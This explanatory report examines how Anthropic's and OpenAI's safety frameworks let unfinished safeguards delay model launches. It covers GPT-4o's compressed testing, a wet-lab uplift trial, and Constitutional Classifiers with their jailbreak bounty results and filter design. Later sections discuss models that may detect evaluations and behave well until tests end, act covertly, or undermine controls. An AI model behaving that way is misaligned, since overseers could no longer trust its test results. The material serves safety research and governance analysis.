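# Safeguard readiness and the timing of AI releases

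## How an unfinished safeguard can hold up a launch

Several companies that build the most capable AI models have published rules about when they may release them. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, may not go on sale until the company has adequate safeguards. Safeguards are technical or organisational measures that lower the risk from a model. A policy that sets out which safeguards each dangerous ability requires is called a safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

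Under these policies, unfinished safeguards can delay the release of a model that is otherwise ready. That might give the people who build and test safeguards real influence over when their company launches a product. It might also give executives a respectable explanation for a delay that has another cause, such as a shortage of computing capacity or a government's objection. The two situations look much alike from outside, and a company would have reason to mention safety in both.

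### What has to be ready

Misuse protections are meant to keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, kept in the public history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026), describe four layers. Access controls loosen or tighten the protections depending on the customer. Classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers, score each answer as the main model writes it, so that the system can step in partway through. Slower monitors then check the text again, with a model that needs little computing power passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, staff patch new jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse), usually by retraining the classifiers.

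A safeguard can remain unfinished after its software is written. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires the company to choose, for every safeguard, a measure of whether it works and a result that counts as good enough. Possible measures include the time staff take to patch a known jailbreak and the number of accounts a hired attacker can open before anyone notices. A team can therefore deliver its filter on schedule and still miss the launch date because red-teamers, who test a system by trying to defeat it, keep getting through.

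Filters are no use against a thief who copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs them elsewhere, so Anthropic planned a second set of protections. More than one person would have to approve access to the weights, the access would expire, and the employee would need a physical security key. Company laptops would run only approved software, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. Changes like these affect everyone's daily work, so they are hard to rush in the week before a launch. They can also be needed earlier than filters. OpenAI's framework calls for security controls while a dangerous model is still in development, but for misuse protections only before outsiders can use it.

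Evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, determine which of these protections apply, and they take time and equipment. To estimate what a determined attacker could extract, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, which may mean preparing a separate variant. Automated tests cover every model in scope, and where they leave doubt, the company can order slower studies, including laboratory work in biology. A model with strong hacking skills also needs a secure place to be tested, and the lack of one can delay its launch as much as a missing filter. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many of the company's research jobs stayed paused in August 2026 until engineers could move them into better isolated environments.

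### From a threshold to a release gate

A release gate is a condition a company must meet before launching a model. Frameworks create gates through if-then rules. If a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, then the company must apply a set of safeguards.

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels that require safeguards. A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to create a known threat. The company must then have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. At the next level, Critical, it also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first applied this rule to a model called Astra.

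Staff compile the evaluation results in a Capabilities Report. If the model appears to have crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which describes each way severe harm could occur, the protection against it, how well that protection works and what risk remains. A committee of internal leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. It judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework does not quantify "sufficiently". OpenAI expects most launches to reuse existing safeguards with little new work, so this review is most likely to delay a launch when a model crosses a threshold for the first time.

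Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. One set of those measures, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), first came into force with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, keeps the ASL-3 protections but drops the general commitment. It still requires delay in narrower cases. For instance, if Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

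### Who can open the gate

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the specialists who know the safeguards best draft a Risk Report, gather comments on it, and send everything to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds relatively little to the danger rival models already pose.

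Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each new model. A launch that falls between two reports is checked instead by the officer, whose duties also include approving deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and "OpenAI Leadership" decides, which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or their designee. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can act without waiting for the group, which in the framework's wording has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them, but nobody has to ask the directors beforehand. The staffing behind the group's recommendations is also in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times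 report that OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

The two companies differ more over who may change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board must approve them in consultation with the trust. At OpenAI, amendments follow the same process as launches, in which the advisory group recommends and leadership decides. If a safeguard is late, OpenAI's chief executive can therefore relax the requirement unless the board steps in, while Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's approval first.

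It is uncertain how much protection that gives a gate in practice. Anthropic revised its policy four times between the rewrite of February 2026 and July, and a new version can take effect on the day the company publishes it. One revision strengthened oversight by letting the trust request outside review of a Risk Report, but other wording has become looser. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called for separate internal reviewers to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report, while version 3.4 calls only for comprehensive internal feedback. OpenAI has gone longer without revising its framework. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 the company announced that it would develop the framework further.

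Neither company gives a vote to the engineers who build the safeguards. These engineers supply the evidence that the voters use, and they are usually the first to know whether a filter works.

### Why a gate might strengthen safety teams

Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of training at the time, argued in 2024 that safety teams still benefit from a rule that blocks a launch until safeguards are ready. Such a rule makes income from the next model depend on safety work, which a company could otherwise fund just when it was convenient. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs an interview podcast, that under Anthropic's policy "our safety teams are under the same pressure as our product teams". He also liked that the policy was based on results, so a company that spent heavily on a safeguard and failed would still be unable to ship.

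The argument is more persuasive about how much effort a company will put into safeguards than about how good they will be. A late product team can cut features, and a safety team under the same pressure may feel pushed to accept a weak filter. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, added that a company might abandon its policy, that its tests might miss what a model can do, and that nobody has invented an adequate safeguard for some abilities that could arrive soon. In that last case, no amount of funding would get the model released, and the company would have a commercial incentive to weaken or drop the safeguard requirement.

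Anthropic came to accept a version of this problem. As Williams and Freund explain, crossing a threshold under the old policy could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. The current policy relies more on a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, as a forcing function (a rule or public goal that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise put off). Anthropic counts this effect among the past successes of its policy, which supports Joseph. It also concedes that the work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which is harder to reconcile with the claim that a gate aligns safety work with those priorities. Joseph's mechanism works as long as executives expect the threshold, the standard and the test results to stay fixed. If one of them is easier to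 change than the safeguard is to finish, executives will be under pressure to change it instead.

### Which task sets the date

Suppose that a company needs three things to launch a model. The model itself will be ready on 1 June, its safeguards on 15 June, and the computing capacity to serve customers on 20 June. The company cannot launch without all three, so the launch date L is the latest of the dates for the model (M), the safeguards (S) and the computing capacity (C):

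L = max(M, S, C)

| | Model | Safeguards | Computing capacity | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1 June | 15 June | 20 June | 20 June |
| Safeguards early | 1 June | 5 June | 20 June | 20 June |
| Safeguards late | 1 June | 10 July | 20 June | 10 July |

In the original plan, computing capacity is the binding constraint, meaning the unfinished task that sets the launch date. If the safeguards team works weekends and finishes on 5 June, the launch stays on 20 June. The company has a release gate, so on 10 June of the original plan an executive could truthfully tell reporters that the model will not launch until its safeguards are ready, but this would not explain the launch date.

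Now suppose that testers find a hole in the filter and the safeguards slip to 10 July. The launch moves to 10 July as well. Each day the engineers save brings it a day closer, until they get back to 20 June and computing capacity takes over again. The delay that the safeguards cause is the difference between the actual launch and the launch that the other two tasks would have allowed:

max(M, S, C) − max(M, C) = 10 July − 20 June = 20 days

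The safeguards slipped by 25 days, but the first five of those days didn't delay the launch because the company was still waiting for computing capacity. An outsider who knew only when the model was finished would see a 39-day wait and might wrongly attribute all of it to safety.

Real schedules are messier, partly because the dates depend on one another. Red-teamers cannot attack the final model before it exists. Monitoring also uses computing capacity. In August 2026, OpenAI put the overhead of its new system at roughly 20% of the computation it monitors. Other teams may slow down once they hear that the safeguards are late, so a task that finishes on the same day as the filter may not have needed that long.

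A gate can also have an effect without delaying a launch. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. If that work goes well, the safeguards are ready by 15 June because of the gate, and the launch isn't delayed. The safety team would have gained money and attention from the gate even though it didn't control the launch date.

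### What executives can do about a late safeguard

When a safeguard does fall behind, executives have five possible responses, and they can combine them.

Developers can wait for safeguards to be ready. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one stage of training on models it meant to release for two weeks while staff extended its monitoring and tested its research environments.

Companies can add staff, money and computing time to finish a safeguard, as Joseph's argument predicts. Leadership is responsible for this under OpenAI's framework, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is under Anthropic's. Adding resources does not always help. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that some research on models is hard to divide among more people because each experiment depends on what the last one taught. The same is probably true of testing a filter against attackers who adapt to it.

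A company can lower the standard that an unfinished safeguard has to meet. OpenAI's framework explicitly allows this in one situation, when another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing its own requirement would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. In other situations, a company can amend its framework, though its motives for doing so are often hard to judge. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It said that short intervals lead to rushed and poorer tests, which is plausible, but the change also relaxed a deadline it had just missed.

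A company can limit the release to chosen partners or testers, which leaves it less misuse to guard against. OpenAI's advisory group may propose such conditions, and the company's framework mentions identity checks, usage limits and a gradual widening of access. The model then has two launch dates, one limited and one general, and a late filter may have delayed only the general one. Meanwhile the company's own staff can often keep using the model, which is called internal deployment. For a model with High hacking ability, OpenAI's framework requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, but requires the misuse filter only for outside customers.

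Finally, they can judge the model less capable, in which case the gate never applies. That judgement may be correct, but it leaves a lot of room for discretion. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, with test scores as one input. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models of that strength. Outsiders will find this response the hardest to detect, because the launch goes ahead on time and no safeguard appears to be missing.

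A company's statement that it waited for safeguards therefore does little to show that they delayed the launch. To judge whether a launch would have come sooner if the safeguard had been ready sooner, it helps to know what the framework required of the model, who could have changed the requirement, whether a planned date moved, and what else was unfinished at the time.

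## GPT-4o and after: safety tests fitted to a launch date

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, the model that would power ChatGPT. It was the company's first big chance to run the tests in its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post for a July 2024 article that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush to meet the date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

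The testers had only one week. Employees complained about this at the time. They expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated its much-advertised safety procedure as an afterthought.

OpenAI disputed part of this account. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised the launch had been stressful for staff. A representative of the team that ran the tests, speaking anonymously, confirmed that the testing took place in one week. He said this was long enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

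The representative's team had prepared for the week in advance. He had seen in April that time would be short, and the team spent the last few weeks before the launch on dry runs. It had human evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model arrived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which had to judge the evidence, that it too would have little time to analyse the results.

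The representative also agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This safeguard gave leaders an alternative to releasing a model that had failed, but it also meant that a bad result probably would not have delayed the May launch.

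Held did mention that OpenAI initially delayed some of the model's multimedia features to continue safety work on them. Unfinished safety work could apparently postpone a feature, even though the main launch went ahead on schedule.

Two former employees suggested that the problem went beyond one launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o came out and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. Saunders had left in February, so his complaint must concern earlier products.

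In a schedule with a working release gate, the launch waits for the slowest task. With GPT-4o, leaders fixed the launch date (L) first, and the testers got whatever time remained after the model was ready (M):

testing time = L − M

If engineers deliver a model three days late under this arrangement, the testers lose three days and the launch stays where it was.

### From six months to a few days

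Despite OpenAI's promise of more time, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and groups had recently had just days to assess the company's newest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The model in question was o3, and the people involved also complained of thinner testing and too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. They believed OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

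The comparison may exaggerate how much testing was lost, because OpenAI had come to rely more on automated tests, which can do in hours what once took people weeks. When a reporter asked about the story the following week, a company spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework, which combines automated tests with slower studies.

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats another detail from the Financial Times, that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. Automation can speed up existing checks, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to look for. People may need to spend weeks experimenting with a model before they know what to check.

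### Why tests are easier to shorten than filters

Testers need a nearly final model because further training can change what a model can do, so results from an early version may not apply to the one customers get. The most important tests therefore come at the end of the schedule, where every earlier delay reduces the time left for them.

With one week instead of six, testers can try fewer ways of drawing out a dangerous ability, and they may have to skip studies with human volunteers. They can still fill in the scorecard and report that they found nothing alarming. An executive who reads that report can't tell from it whether another month of testing would have changed the result.

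A missing misuse filter is much more obvious than a superficial evaluation. If the classifier isn't running, an engineer can type in a dangerous request and show a colleague the reply. A weak filter is harder to spot before launch, but afterwards thousands of people will try to get past it and some will publish their methods. Few people outside the company can discover that an evaluation was superficial. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Post that there were "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies faithfully or use credible methods.

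This difference affects how much influence engineers and testers have over the launch date. An engineer with an unfinished filter can name the missing part and estimate when it will be ready. A tester who asks for two more weeks cannot promise to find anything, so executives have to weigh a definite delay against an uncertain benefit. A worrying discovery greatly strengthens the tester's case, because a model that crosses a capability threshold needs safeguards before release, but from then on the unfinished safeguards hold up the launch. Testing alone is less likely to delay a launch, and least likely when everyone expects the model to pass.

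### The laboratory trial that ended too late

Giving tests all the time they need can leave their results out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic explained that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that a given model posed little risk. Passing wasn't strong evidence of high risk either, since answering questions about viruses is different from handling them. To find out more, Anthropic had supported a wet-lab trial, in which people attempt real laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

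Anthropic did not name the trial. It was probably one that Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, helped to fund the Active Site trial, whose results came out six days before Anthropic's statement.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without safety classifiers, so filters did not hide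 what they could do. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but chance could plausibly explain that gap too. The researchers also broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 cases.

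AI may still have helped novices despite these figures. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. With only nine successes in total, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could thus have hindered novices slightly or helped them considerably, though the help was probably not transformative. The researchers caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

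The trial began on 26 June 2025, a month after Claude Opus 4, one of the models used in it, went on sale. The researchers gave the AI group access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session, so the group did not use the same models throughout. The paper is dated 18 February 2026. If Anthropic had held Opus 4 back until then, it would have waited about nine months and still not had a clear result.

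Faster experiments can give a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one test of practical virology knowledge, average scores rose from 0.051 to 0.277. AI can apparently provide correct answers much more easily than laboratory skill. Both groups in the wet-lab trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A company that runs only tests short enough to finish before a launch may therefore overestimate the danger in biology. Short tests can also underestimate other risks, as with GPT-4, whose capabilities were discovered slowly.

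Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty by applying the relevant safeguards without waiting for proof that they were necessary. This is reasonable when a test cannot finish in time, and it means that the filter has to be ready for release rather than the test. Anthropic also cited the uncertainty as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy that month.

### Whether current methods would find a higher risk

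Extra time is useful only if the tests can detect the danger in question. This is especially doubtful for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because the model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its own analysis that models may notice evaluations more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes.

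METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about their risks, reviewed that part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

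If that assessment is right, a reassuring result is weak evidence about the next, more capable model. Giving Anthropic's staff another month to run the same tests would not help much either, because they lack better methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes a similar point about the whole industry, arguing that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the available tests.

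Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's argument without testing the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

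### How much time outsiders get

METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between March and November 2026, each at least four weeks after the date of the material it covered.

| What METR reviewed | Date of Anthropic's document | Date of METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February | 12 March |
| Automated AI research | February | 8 May |
| Misalignment | August | 20 October |
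| Automated AI research | August | 5 November |

Reviews on this timetable can influence what a company claims and how it treats its next model. After examining the sabotage report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about automated research, and again expected changes to the text. In the last review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low but, more seriously, thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this judgement sixteen weeks after that date.

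Until recently, outside testers often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, considers this insufficient even if testers have enough time. By then, the company's own staff may have used the model for a long time, and some of the worst risks could arise during that internal deployment. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models, which testers can't learn from the model alone.

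OpenAI has begun to give outside evaluators earlier access to its models. In September 2026 it announced that outside groups would be able to assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026). Two months later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even so,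 four months is much longer than the few days that testers reportedly had with o3, and evaluators who are present during training do not have to wait for a finished model.

A more direct remedy would be to fix a minimum testing time by law. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes starting with ten days and perhaps increasing to ninety. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. Training could continue, and the auditor could allow exceptions in an emergency. The proposal mainly concerns a company's own use of its models, but the same rule could apply to public launches. If X is the minimum number of days, the launch could come no earlier than M + X. A late model would then delay the launch instead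 of shortening the tests. However, ten days is only three more than OpenAI's testers had for GPT-4o, and a company could still run weak tests during them.

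## Claude Opus 4, 2025: misuse filters required before launch

On 22 May 2025, a year after GPT-4o, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, together with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The launch depended on misuse filters being finished first. Opus 4 was the first model to carry the stronger protections of ASL-3, which Anthropic applied even though it had not determined that the model needed them.

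### What the policy required

Anthropic's policy required staff to show that a much-improved model fell well short of the capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. If staff couldn't show this, Anthropic had promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then have to apply ASL-3 and check that the model did not need anything stronger.

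Opus 4's test results were inconclusive. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave an average of 25% to people who had only the internet and 63% to people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards. Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53, less than the 2.8 that Anthropic considered an acceptable risk, and all the participants made critical errors. Anthropic would have seen significant additional risk at a multiple of five, but that would have required a score of 125%, so the trial could not have shown the model to be clearly dangerous by that measure.

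Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on a long virology task, above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model needed ASL-3. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat human experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. In Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said of the decision, "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

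Anthropic had chosen ASL-3 before it had these results. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February that its next top model would have the protections whether or not it needed them. It wanted them in place before they became compulsory, and it expected to learn from running them. It called the step precautionary and kept the option of returning to the older protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need the new ones. "Precautionary" slightly understates the obligation, because by launch day staff could not rule out the danger, and in that case the policy required ASL-3.

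### What counted as ready

The policy called for protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Its seven criteria included red-teaming, quick fixes for any vulnerability, and equal protection on outside partners' systems, but it set no pass mark for the red-teaming.

Anthropic had to decide for itself what "robust" meant. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets the word as a duty to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone obtain these weapons and to significantly obstruct them. The company rejected stricter readings, such as guarding against every path or stopping every attack, as disproportionate. It concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, because it expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic predicted that people would be able to find an effective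 universal jailbreak in public on no more than one day in every five to ten.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, as they do under the current policy, but in 2025 they had to tell the board before going ahead. The officer could also decide what the policy's wording meant. If the two had chosen a stricter reading, the same filters would have counted as unfinished in May.

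### How the filters work

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, after the written rules, or constitution, that guide their training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Engineers first list permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. For instance, they permit explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbid helping someone purify restricted ones. A language model without safety training then writes example questions and answers of each kind. Software translates and rewords the examples and disguises some of them with known jailbreaks, while another model generates new attacks. The engineers also add harmless text so that the classifiers learn not to block it. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

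One classifier reads the user's request. A second reads the answer as the main model writes it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability *p* that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer at the first token where

p > threshold

Engineers choose the filter's threshold. Lowering it stops more attacks but also refuses more innocent questions, so a filter can look strong if its refusals aren't counted. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. An improved version, trained on chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model on its own.

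Before launch, Anthropic therefore worked partly on making the filters cheap to run and unobtrusive. It also limited the Opus 4 filters at first to biological weapons and let vetted customers with a legitimate need apply for an exemption.

### What the red-teamers found

Sharma and colleagues tested the strict prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if another language model rated it at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer would be.

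The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. The most successful participant answered six questions across all attempts combined, counting only answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Six out of ten sounds alarming, but a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs help with most of them. Suppose that a project has ten steps and that an attacker has an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one. The chance of getting all ten is

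0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about one in 165. Sharma and colleagues used a more forgiving model, in which partial answers also help, and still found that the filters could greatly reduce the danger for long projects. Real attackers can retry a failed question, however, and some steps matter much more than others.

A later public challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people got past the filters on the first. Four got past them on all eight, which showed that universal jailbreaks did exist. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. The answers they got usually contained less detail than an unprotected model would have given, though this was probably in part because they moved on as soon as an answer passed.

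Neither exercise tested the filters that Anthropic released. Those were smaller and refused fewer requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be weaker. In automated tests, a near-final version blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks that had once extracted substantial detail, while the prototype blocked 93.1%. People attacking the new filters also found a few jailbreaks that might have worked. Perrigo reported that by launch day, Anthropic had paid $25,000 for one universal jailbreak and patched it.

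Anthropic could meet its own standard despite such discoveries because the standard covered both the strength of the safeguards and their repair. Engineers could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in one or two hours, although deploying it sometimes took days. In an experiment, they trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half of a set of attacks, and the success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

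### Later versions

The filters improved considerably after the launch. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit the older design because it judged questions and answers separately. They built a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they added a classifier that needs less compute to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges.

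In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the signals inside the main model as it writes. It costs almost nothing, because the main model has already produced those signals. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a full classifier, and the system then combined the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The table gives the results for each design. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the normal detail.

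| Filter design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer judged separately | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are clearer than the gains in strength. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate they would have found about four, so the final version is probably stronger, but one success is too few to be sure. The results also depend on who is attacking. Participants in the paid programme found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage version without a probe, but experts outside the programme did,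 using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic therefore launched Opus 4 with filters that were good enough under its own interpretation of the policy. About eight months later, its researchers published filters that used much less compute and were probably stronger.

### Getting the rest of the company to cooperate

A filter is useful only if the company runs it wherever customers can reach the model. In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, gave a personal account of what this took. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap, and update those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. They also had to make sure partners selling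 Claude on other platforms ran the same classifiers under the same rules.

These jobs belonged to departments with different managers and priorities. Many of the people involved were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The classifier researchers could build an excellent filter, but they could not order a product team to install it or a sales team to disappoint a customer. One uncooperative department could have left a gap that made everyone else's work much less useful.

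Karnofsky credits the policy with solving this problem. It made resistance to jailbreaks a stated company goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people across departments to pursue it. An engineer who needed help could point to a public commitment instead of arguing each time that the work mattered. He thinks Anthropic would not have achieved the same level of protection without something very much like the policy, and that the researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of it.

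The safeguards report kept up some of this pressure after the launch. When colleagues proposed exemptions or changes to the filters, Karnofsky often heard the objection that the company would have to explain them in the next update. People could still make a change if they were willing to defend it.

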